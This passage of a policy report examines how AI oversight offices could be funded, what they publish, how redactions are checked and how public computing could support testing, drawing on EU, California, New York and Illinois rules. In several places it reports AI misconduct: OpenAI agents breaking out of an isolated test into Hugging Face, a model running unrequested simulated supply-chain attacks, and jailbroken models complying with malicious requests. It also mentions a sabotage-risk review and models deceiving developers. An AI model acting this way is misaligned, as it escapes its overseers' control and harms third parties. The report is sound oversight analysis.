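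The department gained the power to charge virtual-currency businesses in June 2022, and its rule took effect the following April. If an AI rule took as long, starting when the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, the department could not send the first bills until that autumn. Taxpayers would have to fund the office until then.

### The EU's cap on income

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. The companies pay for this through a yearly fee. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) divides the estimated cost among the services according to how many users each has and how many days it was supervised that year.

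No provider pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income (profit) for the preceding financial year. Providers still below their own limits must cover any shortfall caused by the cap.

The cap lets a loss-making company pay nothing. Suppose Larkfield, the company in the earlier example, has $3 billion in revenue and spends $4 billion, much of it on chips and research. Its net income is minus $1 billion, so its fee is capped at zero. Its models would need as much review as a profitable rival's, and the rival would have to pay more to cover Larkfield's share.

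The regulation mentions loss-making providers when it explains the cap, so this result is deliberate. Protecting a struggling platform may be sensible, but an AI developer can make a loss simply because investors are funding rapid growth. The rule would also treat similar laboratories differently, because a provider with consolidated accounts must use the profit of its whole group. A laboratory inside a profitable technology company would pay, while an independent one with the same revenue and risks might not.

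If this cap applied to an AI office costing $10 million, the developers would need combined profits of at least $20 billion to fund it fully. If they all lost money, the office would collect nothing. A limit based on revenue would avoid this. California's ballot measure bases the assessment on revenue in most cases, but can use research and development spending in the state instead. That option would apply to a well-funded developer with almost no sales.

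### The September 2025 judgments

On September 10, 2025, the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, annulled the decisions that applied the user-based formula to set 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). The companies successfully challenged how the Commission had made the rules, but did not overturn the obligation to pay.

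To compare platforms, the Commission estimated their user numbers with data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the providers' own figures. The General Court of the European Union rejected this argument in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). The providers had counted users in different ways and some had not supplied their figures, so the Commission had good reason to apply one method to all of them.

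The European Commission had put its method for counting users in an annex to each company's fee decision. The court held that counting users was an essential part of calculating the fee, so the method belonged in a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block. The existing regulation only listed the sources from which the Commission could take user numbers. The court was not persuaded by the Commission's objection that a more detailed regulation might need updating every year.

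TikTok got no immediate refund because the judges kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgment became final. They did this because repaying the fees at once could have left the Commission without money to supervise anyone. They did not rule on TikTok's separate challenges to how the Commission applies the income cap.

The Commission said the ruling required only a "formal correction", according to *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (Brussels Signal, 2025). That is fair about the duty to pay, but the uncertainty has continued. *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported in August 2026 that fee disputes were continuing and that smaller services could not be sure whether they crossed the 45 million-user threshold.

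To avoid a similar dispute, New York's department should consult the companies and then define "pro rata" in a regulation, rather than introduce a formula in the first invoices. The regulation should also specify whose revenue figures count, for which year, and how the department will treat revenue from a business that sells AI together with other products.

### Dividing $10 million among five developers

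Suppose an office with 40 posts costs $10 million a year. Each of five developers pays a fixed $500,000, because even a small company's filing takes time to review. The office splits the remaining $7.5 million among them in proportion to their revenue.

| Share of combined revenue | Fixed charge | Revenue charge | Total bill | Bill if the largest leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.5 million | $3.75 million | $4.25 million | None |
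| 30% | $0.5 million | $2.25 million | $2.75 million | $5.3 million |
| 12% | $0.5 million | $0.9 million | $1.4 million | $2.42 million |
| 5% | $0.5 million | $0.375 million | $0.875 million | $1.3 million |
| 3% | $0.5 million | $0.225 million | $0.725 million | $0.98 million |

If the five companies have combined revenue of $100 billion, the smallest has $3 billion, the same as Larkfield. Its bill comes to 0.024 percent of revenue, nearly three times the largest company's rate. A smaller fixed charge would narrow that difference, but the largest company could then complain that it was paying far more than its files cost to review. Proposition 26 would require a California office to justify the split, so the office should record how many hours its staff spend on each developer.

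**Departures and reserves.** If the largest developer leaves and the office's costs stay the same, the second-largest company's bill almost doubles. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rarely has this problem because it has so many payers. Assuming a fixed total to recover, the return of Michigan's Palisades reactor to the operating fleet reduced each of the other 94 reactors' annual fees by only about $59,000, or 1 percent.

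The office might save some money when a developer leaves. If its costs fell to $8 million, the second company would owe $4.1 million instead of $5.3 million. But ending leases and reassigning staff would take time. A reserve of $4.25 million would keep the other four bills unchanged for a year while the office adjusted. The office could build that reserve over four years by adding about 11 percent to every bill. The law should cap the reserve and require the office to return any excess to the companies. Otherwise, they could reasonably object that they were paying more than the cost of oversight.

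Under the EU's income cap, the other developers' bills would rise in the same way if the largest company stayed but made a loss. This would be worse for the office than the company leaving, because the office would still have to review that company's models and so could not cut its costs.

**Advance billing.** An office that bills only after doing the work needs outside funding to pay its first salaries. The EU collects each year's fee by the end of the previous year. New York sends its virtual-currency businesses four estimated bills during the year, each due within 30 days. On New York's schedule, Larkfield would pay $181,250 a quarter.

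Neither method raises money until there is someone to charge. California's proposed commission would start with a loan from the state, which it would have to repay with interest within three years of the first yearly assessments. That is workable if the state can be confident that several companies will stay long enough for their payments to cover the loan.

**True-ups.** Cost estimates are often wrong, especially when an office is new. The European Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024 to supervise platforms in 2025, europe.pub reported, but spent €42.56 million. Late hiring was one reason for the surplus, which was more than a quarter of the money charged. Under the EU's rules, a surplus reduces a later year's estimate and a deficit increases it.

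A true-up compares the estimated bills with what the office spent. If the office in the example spent only $8 million, the largest company's final bill would fall by $1 million and Larkfield's by $60,000. New York's virtual-currency rule makes this adjustment at the end of each fiscal year. For AI developers, this is better than carrying the money forward for long, because a company that overpaid might leave before it benefited, and a new competitor might benefit instead.

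**Exemptions.** If the law exempted Larkfield to help a young company compete, someone else would have to pay its $725,000. If the office spread that amount over the other four companies by the same formula, the largest would pay about $374,000 more. In California, that company could argue that its fee now covered the review of a competitor's models.

The NRC's fee rules handle exemptions better. They exclude $13.7 million for exempt nonprofit educational institutions and $10.4 million for small businesses from the total that fees must recover, so taxpayers bear the cost instead of other licensees. Developers of advanced reactors also pay a reduced rate of $154 an hour, which excludes overheads. A legislature that wants to encourage small AI developers should likewise use taxes to fund their fee reductions.

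New York's $500 million revenue threshold is in effect a large exemption. In the example, a company that crossed it by a dollar would immediately owe the full fixed charge of $0.5 million. Phasing in that charge as revenue rose from $500 million to $1 billion would remove the jump and cost the other payers little.

**Late payment.** The EU charges interest on late fees at the European Central Bank's refinancing rate plus 3.5 percentage points. Interest compensates the regulator but would be a small expense for a large AI developer. At 6 percent a year, the largest company in the example could pay its $4.25 million fee three months late for about $64,000 in interest, and the office would be without more than two-fifths of its income in the meantime.

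New York's RAISE Act bans developers from operating without paying their assessments, but the consequences of breaking that ban are unclear. For an unpaid assessment, the office can impose "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which could mean the debt itself or an additional penalty of the same size. The daily fine for missing or false disclosure statements does not apply to late payments, and nonpayment is not among the violations for which the attorney general can seek penalties.

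The department can suspend or revoke the license of a virtual-currency company that does not pay, but AI developers in New York have no such license. The legislature should therefore state that the office can collect unpaid fees with interest and add a penalty that grows with the delay. The office should keep reviewing a developer's filings while its fees are unpaid, because otherwise a developer could avoid scrutiny by refusing to pay.

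## What to publish and what to withhold

After reviewing a filing, an office must decide how much of what it learned to publish. California's proposed Frontier Model Division would have published "summarized findings", which could have meant a single paragraph a year. State laws passed since then are more specific, but they leave most of the writing and nearly all of the redacting to developers.

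### What publication is for and what it can harm

Larkfield, the company in the earlier example, tested whether its model would help with a virus, then changed the model before release. If the office publishes its findings, a hospital choosing between Larkfield's model and a rival's can ask about those tests before it signs a contract. This gives Larkfield a commercial reason to test the version it releases next time, and other developers can look for the same mistake in their own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gives a similar reason for disclosing some of its own safety failures.

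Publication also lets outsiders check the regulator. If an office accepts 40 filings in a row, the companies may be careful or the office may not be reading the files, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing its reasons.

An independent review can also dispute a developer's account. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, examined the argument using nonpublic material and published a review, which concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. A customer who read only Anthropic's report would not have seen this objection.

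Some details would help attackers, such as the wording that got past Larkfield's virus filter. The office can usually withhold the wording and still report how often the filter failed. Trade secrets are harder to separate from the findings, because facts that reveal a model's risks, such as how the developer trained it, may also be what a competitor wants.

Publicity can also make people less candid. Engineers may stop writing down near misses if they expect newspapers to report every one, and the office would then lose its best evidence.

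### What the state laws make public

California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish safety documents, and all three have officials report on incidents. The table shows who writes each document and who checks what the writer leaves out.

| Document | Writer | What the writer may leave out | Who checks the omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and model report, California | Developer | Trade secrets; details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | No routine check |
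| Same documents, Illinois | Developer | Same grounds | Outside auditor, from 2028 |
| Audit report, Illinois | Auditor, then redacted by the developer | Same grounds | No routine check |
| Yearly incident report, California (from January 2027) | Office of Emergency Services | Companies' names and the same sensitive details | Nobody outside the office |
| Yearly whistleblower report, California (from January 2027) | Attorney general | The same, plus anything that would expose an employee | Nobody outside the office |
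| Yearly incident report, New York (from January 2028) | AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Companies' names | Nobody outside the office |
| Yearly incident report, Illinois (from January 2029) | Emergency management agency, with the attorney general | Companies' names and the same sensitive details | Nobody outside the two offices |

Under SB 53, a large developer's report on a new model must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the law doesn't set a standard for any of these disclosures. A developer that ran poor tests but described them accurately would still meet its duty to publish.

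A large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses and manages the risks from models it uses internally, but it doesn't have to publish the assessments. An earlier draft required publication, but legislators removed the requirement to meet opponents' objections. The state receives confidential summaries instead. Developers file these and incident reports through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to the California Department of Technology. The public can't obtain the summaries or the reports through a records request.

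The first yearly incident report is due on January 1, 2027, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the Legislature as its recipient. The report may be very short, because the theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so that breach would count only if it fit a narrower category, for models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A legislator who reads that there were no incidents in 2026 could draw the wrong conclusion, so the emergency office should explain in the report what the definition excludes.

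The attorney general's first report on whistleblowers is due the same day. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law), it goes to the Legislature and the governor and must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. New York will have no equivalent report because its act contains no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

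Illinois adds the most because it alone requires an outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives a developer 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a redacted copy and a summary. The report must describe any material departures from the law, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer writes the summary, but the auditor should write it, because it is probably all that most people will read.

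### Who checks the redactions

California and Illinois both require a developer to describe and justify each redaction, but only as far as the reason for the redaction allows, so a company could argue that even its explanation must stay secret. The company must also keep the unredacted text for five years, which helps a prosecutor who already suspects something but not an ordinary reader.

Illinois provides a partial check on developers' redactions. Auditors see the unredacted framework and model reports and check compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the redaction rule, so they can ask whether a passage marked as a trade secret really is one. But nobody has a duty to check the redactions in the audit report itself. The developer makes them after the auditor has finished, and the act guarantees officials only the redacted version. The federal FRONTIER Act would do better,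 because officials would receive unredacted copies of redacted reports.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how an outsider can do this job. Anthropic had written a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might act against the company's intentions, and had removed five passages from the public version. METR read all five and asked four questions about them:

- What kind of information had Anthropic removed, and how much?
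- Were its stated reasons accurate?
- Did the redactions balance the company's interests fairly against the public's?
- Did any of them bear on METR's own disagreements with the report?

Anthropic had labeled four of the passages as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It judged that publishing any of the five would do Anthropic some harm without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, but that the company could have released some information from one of them.

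This is a useful model for a government office, but METR did not assess what Anthropic had left out of the report from the start. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that an automated scan of its training tasks had failed to run on 4 percent of them. Anthropic then checked those tasks by hand, which largely reassured METR. A reviewer who only compared the redacted and unredacted versions of a report would not learn this, so reviewers also need the right to ask for the evidence behind the report.

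Anthropic has also tried a cheaper check, in which its own model, Claude, read a redacted incident in one of the company's risk reports. The Next Web reports that Claude judged the incident important and said the company could publish it in some form. It is mildly encouraging that Claude did not simply agree with Anthropic, but the company was free to ignore the answer, whereas an official could order it to publish.

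An office should receive every document unredacted and approve each redaction. Every redaction should have an end date, because few secrets in this industry deserve permanent protection. A software weakness may need to stay secret for two months and a training method for several years.

### Why anonymity fails with five filers

Suppose five developers file with a state, and its yearly report says that one developer reported two thefts of model weights. If newspapers covered break-ins at one of them, Larkfield, in June and September, informed readers will know which developer it was. The current definitions make the match easier because a theft counts only if someone dies or is hurt, which the press is very unlikely to miss. New York and Illinois also publish the names of the large developers that have filed, so readers already have most of the list of candidates.

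Readers might be able to identify Larkfield even without press reports, because the other four companies could each tell customers that nobody had stolen their weights, and only Larkfield would stay silent.

Statistical agencies often deal with this problem by withholding any figure that comes from fewer than three contributors, because with only two, each can subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's. If two of the five developers had incidents, that rule would remove even the total, and the report would contain almost nothing.

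Anonymity works much better in aviation. NASA's confidential reporting system for American pilots, controllers and other staff receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and thousands of crews could have sent a report about a misheard altitude. Careful editing cannot give the same protection when there are only five AI companies.

A legislature would do better to have the office name the company after a delay of, say, 90 days, or sooner if the company has fixed the problem. The office could still withhold the method of attack. Developers might respond by defining an incident as narrowly as they can, which is a real drawback. But reporting is a legal duty, and in Illinois a developer that fails to report can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The office could keep confidential any near misses that companies report voluntarily, since it has no other way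 to learn of them.

Whistleblowers need stronger protection than companies do. California's report covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and there may be very few of them. If six people at Larkfield test for biological risks and the report mentions "a complaint that managers skipped virus tests", managers could narrow the source to those six. The attorney general should publish the number of complaints and what investigators did about them, but omit a complaint's subject if it could identify who made it.

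### Government evaluations that name the model

Two government bodies already publish test results under the names of the models. The UK AI Security Institute tests many leading models before release, with their developers' cooperation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* describes the institute's September 28, 2026 report on a prerelease version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) on targets outside the task. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3 percent.

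These numbers are far more useful to a buyer than an anonymous summary, but only if they are published with the test conditions. The attacks took place entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off, so a headline with only the 29.2 percent would overstate what an ordinary customer's copy might do. The conditions should appear next to the result, not in an appendix.

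CAISI, the American counterpart in the Department of Commerce, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need the company's permission to test them and did not risk losing access by publishing bad results. An office that tests unreleased models by invitation does run that risk, so it has more reason to soften its findings. A law that gives the office a right of access should also require it to publish every evaluation in the same format, whether the developer is American or foreign and whether the result is good or bad.

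### The audit regulator's twelve-month rule

The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, divides each inspection report into two parts. The first part is public and describes audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. It names the firm but not the companies it audited. The second part contains criticisms of the firm's quality control, such as poor training or weak supervision. By law, those criticisms stay private if the firm fixes the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction within twelve months.

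The PCAOB does publish its criticisms of a firm's quality control when the firm fails to fix the problems in time. In October 2011, it published criticisms of Deloitte from an inspection report dated May 2008, the first time it had done this to one of the four largest firms. Albert Nagy, an accounting researcher, found in 2014 that audit firms lost market share after the PCAOB published this part of their reports, so firms have a good reason to meet the deadline. But Deloitte's clients waited more than three years to read the criticisms, and if a firm fixes its problems in time, its clients never see them.

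Twelve months is far too long for AI. In the earlier example, Larkfield releases three models in a year, so its customers could buy two more before learning that its testing was poor. Sixty days would be a more sensible limit for faults in record-keeping or management, which a company can usually fix quickly.

The PCAOB's rule of publishing the faults that a firm has not fixed works badly for security weaknesses. If former employees can still copy Larkfield's weights, publishing that fact would show thieves a way to steal them, and Larkfield would know that the office could not safely carry out its threat to publish. The office should instead keep such a weakness secret while it is open, use fines or orders to get it closed, and then publish what was wrong and how long it lasted. Larkfield would still be somewhat embarrassed after a prompt repair, but less than if its customers read that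 the repair had taken five months.

### Different readers, different levels of detail

Kalkar and colleagues avoid a single choice between publishing and withholding by giving each group of readers a different amount:

- **Full findings** go to the company and to the body that oversees the private verifiers, or IVOs. Regulators and courts can see them where they need to order a remedy or decide a case.
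- **Case-specific findings** go to whoever is settling a dispute about access or results.
- **Findings about use** go to the developer and to the business using its model, without either seeing the other's secrets.
- **Anonymous, combined findings** go to legislators and to the bodies that set standards or check test methods.
- **A public statement** gives the scope of the evaluation, its overall result and its limitations.

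The company would first have a chance to respond. It could correct a fault, and the IVO would then test again and check that the correction had not broken something else. Or it could dispute the finding, and a panel of other IVOs would give a second opinion. The assessment record would show any disagreement that remained.

The third level would help the hospital in the earlier example, which needs to know how the model performs with its own patients and staff. The fourth suits the market the paper describes, with hundreds of assessed businesses, but among a handful of frontier developers it would fail for the same reason as the states' anonymous reports. I would also put unresolved disputes into the public statement, because a disagreement "visible" only in a record the public can't read gives buyers no warning.

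The proposal leaves open how much protection a company's information needs, and Kalkar and colleagues concede that nobody has an agreed or tested answer. If the company decides this itself, it can cut most of the substance from the public statement without technically suppressing the finding.

### What embedded evaluators may publish

That problem arose almost as soon as Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their labs. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

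Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full texts, only the removal of confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether there had been major redactions. Both companies have a fair concern, because an evaluator who has seen one laboratory's methods might take them to another. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but shrink a pool of evaluators that is already too small.

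The review of the Hugging Face breach shows how a company can influence a report without having a veto over it. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. The evaluators also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from the company, though they said they had removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that they made some decisions partly for fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents, which is a strong argument for giving evaluators access by law.

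*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes and criticizes the agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluators on November 16. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

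A stricter condition covers what employees tell the evaluators. Apollo can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Under this rule, if an engineer at Larkfield told an evaluator of 300 unreported tests and there was no written record, the public might learn only that the company had declined to confirm something. Transluce, another of the four, can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

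Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that these terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They may have a grievance, but the terms at least partly support their argument. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

A statute could settle most of this by letting a developer propose redactions within, say, ten working days, having a government official decide on them, and forbidding the developer to edit anything else. The evaluator would publish its conclusion on schedule even if a redaction were still in dispute.

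### When readers mistake a finding for a guarantee

A favorable finding can mislead people too. Larkfield's sales staff would want to tell the hospital that the government has accepted the model's safety certification. Most buyers would take this to mean that the model is safe, although the office may have checked only a third of the claims.

The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose information but leaves investors to judge the investment. Securities law also forbids anyone to tell investors that the SEC has approved an investment, and it requires the cover of a prospectus to state that the SEC has not done so. An AI law could require a similar disclaimer at the top of every finding and fine developers that advertise an acceptance as an endorsement.

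A published finding needs more than one sentence if the law treats it as more than evidence. Kalkar and colleagues want findings to be "evidence, not verdicts", which regulators, courts and insurers can weigh for themselves. But they note that a company with a favorable assessment under Connecticut's pilot can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil lawsuits. That gives companies a reason to volunteer, but a court should look at what the assessors tested before giving their conclusion any weight. For the same reason, a published finding should state how many claims the office checked and when the finding stops applying.

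### A model finding

The finding below is for Larkfield's February model. The result is "accepted with corrections", one of four the office can give, and the whole document fits on a page.

| | |
|---|---|
| **Notice** | This is not a government approval or a finding that the model is safe. |
| **Version tested** | The version released on February 10, with its public filters on. This finding does not cover the June model or any substantially changed version. |
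| **Access given** | Full test logs, the released model, and interviews with four employees. Larkfield supplied the logs of a contractor's 300 attempts only after reviewers asked for them. |
| **Tests run** | Larkfield made 2,000 attempts to get help with growing a dangerous virus. The office repeated 200 of them. |
| **Result** | Accepted with corrections on May 20. Larkfield's attempts produced no complete answers and four partial ones. The office's produced neither. Larkfield's original tests used an earlier version of the model, and its certification omitted two partial answers that the contractor had obtained. Larkfield has corrected both faults. |
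| **Limits** | The office checked 20 of the certification's 60 claims. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate of partial answers could be as high as about 0.5 percent under these test conditions. More skilled attackers might do better. |
| **Withheld** | The wording of the attempts and the content of the partial answers, for public safety. An official who did not work on the review approved both redactions and will reconsider them in a year. |
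| **Unresolved disputes** | Larkfield maintains that none of the four partial answers would help someone grow the virus. The office's biologist believes that two of them would. |

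## Public computing for research and testing

When the office in the earlier example repeated 200 of Larkfield's virus tests, it needed both access to the model and computers to run it on. Most people outside the leading AI companies have neither. Some legislators have therefore proposed public compute, computing capacity that government owns or pays for, in bills that also impose safety duties on developers.

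### Why safety bills include computers

SB 1047 and SB 53 both included CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California. The California Legislature's findings in the July 2024 draft of SB 1047 gave the state an "essential role" in keeping computing accessible to academic researchers and start-ups as well as large companies. Sponsors of SB 53 argued that the cluster would help smaller start-ups and pointed to a similar one in New York, according to the Senate floor analysis.

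Offering public computing can also help win support for a regulatory bill. The University of California, a likely home for the cluster, supported SB 53. But AI researchers at seven of its campuses had opposed SB 1047, which also promised them a cluster, so the offer doesn't overcome every objection. It also makes little sense as compensation for regulation, because a start-up that trains small models has no duties under either bill. The better reason to include public computing is that outsiders need computers to check developers' safety claims.

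### Three uses with different needs

| Use | Machines | Access to models | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | From one server to several hundred chips | Weights of open models; permission to study closed ones | Weeks or months, planned ahead |
| Official testing | A few servers, isolated from other users | The exact version in use, with and without its safeguards | Days, at short notice |
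| Start-ups and universities | Many chips shared among many users | Usually only openly available models | All year |

A cluster that suits one of these uses may be a poor fit for another. Students need easy access from their laptops, while an examiner testing whether a model can break into computers needs to isolate the model from other users. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test that was supposed to be isolated, and a public cluster with thousands of users would give such agents many nearby targets.

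Whether the state should buy or rent machines also depends on the use. Suppose a chip costs $15,000 a year to own and run, or $3 an hour to rent. Owning is cheaper only if the chip is busy for more than 5,000 hours a year, or 57 percent of the time. University researchers could easily keep it that busy, but an office that examines a couple of dozen models a year probably could not. The office would do better to rent, or to reserve time on a machine that researchers use the rest of the year.

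### What $400,000 of computing buys

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in credits for running an AI model, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A budget of the same size would be useful for testing.

In late 2025, cloud companies charged roughly $2 to $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. At $3, the budget buys about 133,000 chip-hours, enough to run 512 chips for 11 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a long training run. Training a model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore take 69 million chip-hours and cost about $208 million, or 520 times the budget. Newer chips would lower the cost of both training and testing.

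Testing an existing model takes far less computing than training one. Suppose Larkfield's model uses 200 billion of its parameters (the numbers set in training) to process each token (a word or part of one). Each token then takes about 400 billion operations. If each of the 2,000 virus attempts involves 20,000 tokens, the attempts together take 1.6 × 10^19 operations. Larkfield's training run took about 19 million times as many.

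Chips are usually less efficient at answering questions than at training a model. At 10 percent of full speed, the attempts would take 44 chip-hours and cost $133. If the model has a trillion parameters in total, it would need two eight-chip servers to hold it in memory, but those servers would finish the attempts in an afternoon.

Tests in which a model works on its own for hours cost more. A thousand hacking tasks, at 5 million tokens each, would take about 5,600 chip-hours and cost $17,000. That is still much less than the examiners' time, which costs about $417,000 per model in the earlier example.

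Some safety research requires training a model, for instance when researchers build in a hidden fault to see whether their tests can find it. An experiment one-thousandth the size of the threshold run would cost about $208,000. Few doctoral students could pay that, so public computing could help this kind of research more than it would help official testing.

An examiner can't run even a cheap test if the developer won't provide the model. Buying more chips doesn't give the examiner a closed model's weights, or a version with its filters switched off. OpenAI, the company under investigation, gave METR free credits, and the model METR used to analyze the records belonged to the same family as the one that took part in the attack. With a public cluster, METR could have used an open model instead, but it would still have needed OpenAI to hand over the records.

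Depending on developers also affects how examiners behave. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Free computing would reduce that pressure, but less than a legal right to test the model would.

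### CalCompute without an appropriation

The July 2024 draft of SB 1047 put the Department of Technology in charge of CalCompute. The department would have hired consultants from universities, national laboratories and elsewhere to create it. CalCompute's main purposes were research into the safe deployment of large AI models and "equitable innovation". The consultants would have had to study existing cloud companies and their prices, propose how to choose projects, and report every year. The work could begin only after the Legislature appropriated money for it.

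SB 53 made the first step smaller. It called for a consortium in the Government Operations Agency to write a framework for the cluster and submit it to the Legislature by January 1, 2027. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists its 14 members:

- four from universities and national laboratories, whom the secretary of the agency appoints;
- four technology experts, also the secretary's choice;
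- three from labor organizations, whom the Speaker of the Assembly appoints;
- three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists, whom the Senate Rules Committee appoints.

The secretary would therefore choose eight of the 14 members. No seat is reserved for start-ups, although sponsors named them as beneficiaries. The law requires the cluster to include a "fully owned and hosted" cloud platform and staff to run it and help its users. Members must try to place the cluster within the University of California, which could accept private donations for it.

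Nobody has published a good estimate of what CalCompute would cost. The agency's $2.5 million figure covered only the planning and the report, and the Assembly Committee on Appropriations noted that the agency could not break it down. The committee called the cost of operating the cluster "unknown but potentially significant".

The state has so far appropriated no money for CalCompute, which was left out of the budget in May 2026. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster, explains that the official consortium can't exist until it is funded. An independent group then formed its own consortium with the agency's approval, according to its director, Daniel Romo, in StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). It includes researchers from seven California universities. An appeal on the funding site Manifund, *calcompute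 framework report research funding*, also seeks private donations for the research.

At the start of December, the group was preparing its report for the January deadline and mapping which institutions already had computing capacity, which needed more and how they could share it. This work is useful, and volunteers may do it well, but legislative leaders did not appoint anyone to the group, so it is making its recommendations without the labor and consumer representatives that SB 53 was meant to guarantee.

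California's community colleges want $21 million for an AI network, and the University of California is considering something similar (Echelman, 2026, *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers*). If those plans go ahead first, CalCompute might work better by connecting and enlarging existing clusters than as one new building.

### New York, the federal pilot and Britain

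Three existing programs show how much the choice of operator affects who can use the machines.

| | Empire AI, New York | US National AI Research Resource pilot | UK AI Research Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | More than $500 million in public and private commitments by 2025 | Existing federal machines and donated services; up to $35 million offered in 2025 for an operations center | £225 million for its largest machine, Isambard-AI; £36 million announced in 2026 to expand the Cambridge site |
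| Capacity | A second machine with about 300 chips, announced in 2025 | Time on several supercomputers and commercial clouds | 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI, which opened fully in July 2025 |
| Operator | A consortium of universities and research institutions | National Science Foundation, with other agencies and companies | Universities of Bristol and Cambridge, with government funding |
| Access | Researchers at member institutions | American researchers and teachers, by application | Researchers and smaller companies, by application; priority for the AI Security Institute |

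Empire AI has secure funding and a clear group of users, but an independent evaluator would normally need a partner at a member university to use it. The federal pilot, which began in January 2024, reaches many more institutions without building anything, but it relies partly on contributions from technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023, a federal task force proposed a full version costing $2.6 billion over six years, and the pilot has never had funding on that scale.

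Britain comes closest to combining public computing with official testing, because its AI Security Institute gets priority over other researchers on the country's public computers. The institute has the computing power it needs, but it still depends on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models.

None of these programs could easily compete with a frontier laboratory. Isambard-AI would need about 530 days to train a model at California's threshold, even if it ran nothing else, at the chip speed assumed earlier. It could finish the experiment one-thousandth that size in about 13 hours.

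### Should one body promote and police AI?

In a report on November 16, 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended making CalCompute a publicly owned resource that independent researchers could use to test advanced models. The report also proposed mandatory standards and licensed verifiers, who would have sufficient access to models and send the state unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The agency already has to designate verifiers under SB 813, so it could end up both choosing the verifiers and overseeing the CalCompute cluster, which is meant to help the industry grow.

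Combining the jobs has some advantages. Engineers who run a large cluster learn how models behave and fail, and an oversight office would struggle to hire them just for occasional tests. Researchers and examiners could also share expensive machines. California's leaders see no conflict between safety and innovation. Nick Maduros, the agency's secretary, calls them "two sides of the same coin" in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom called innovation and growth "fully compatible" with sensible regulation in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

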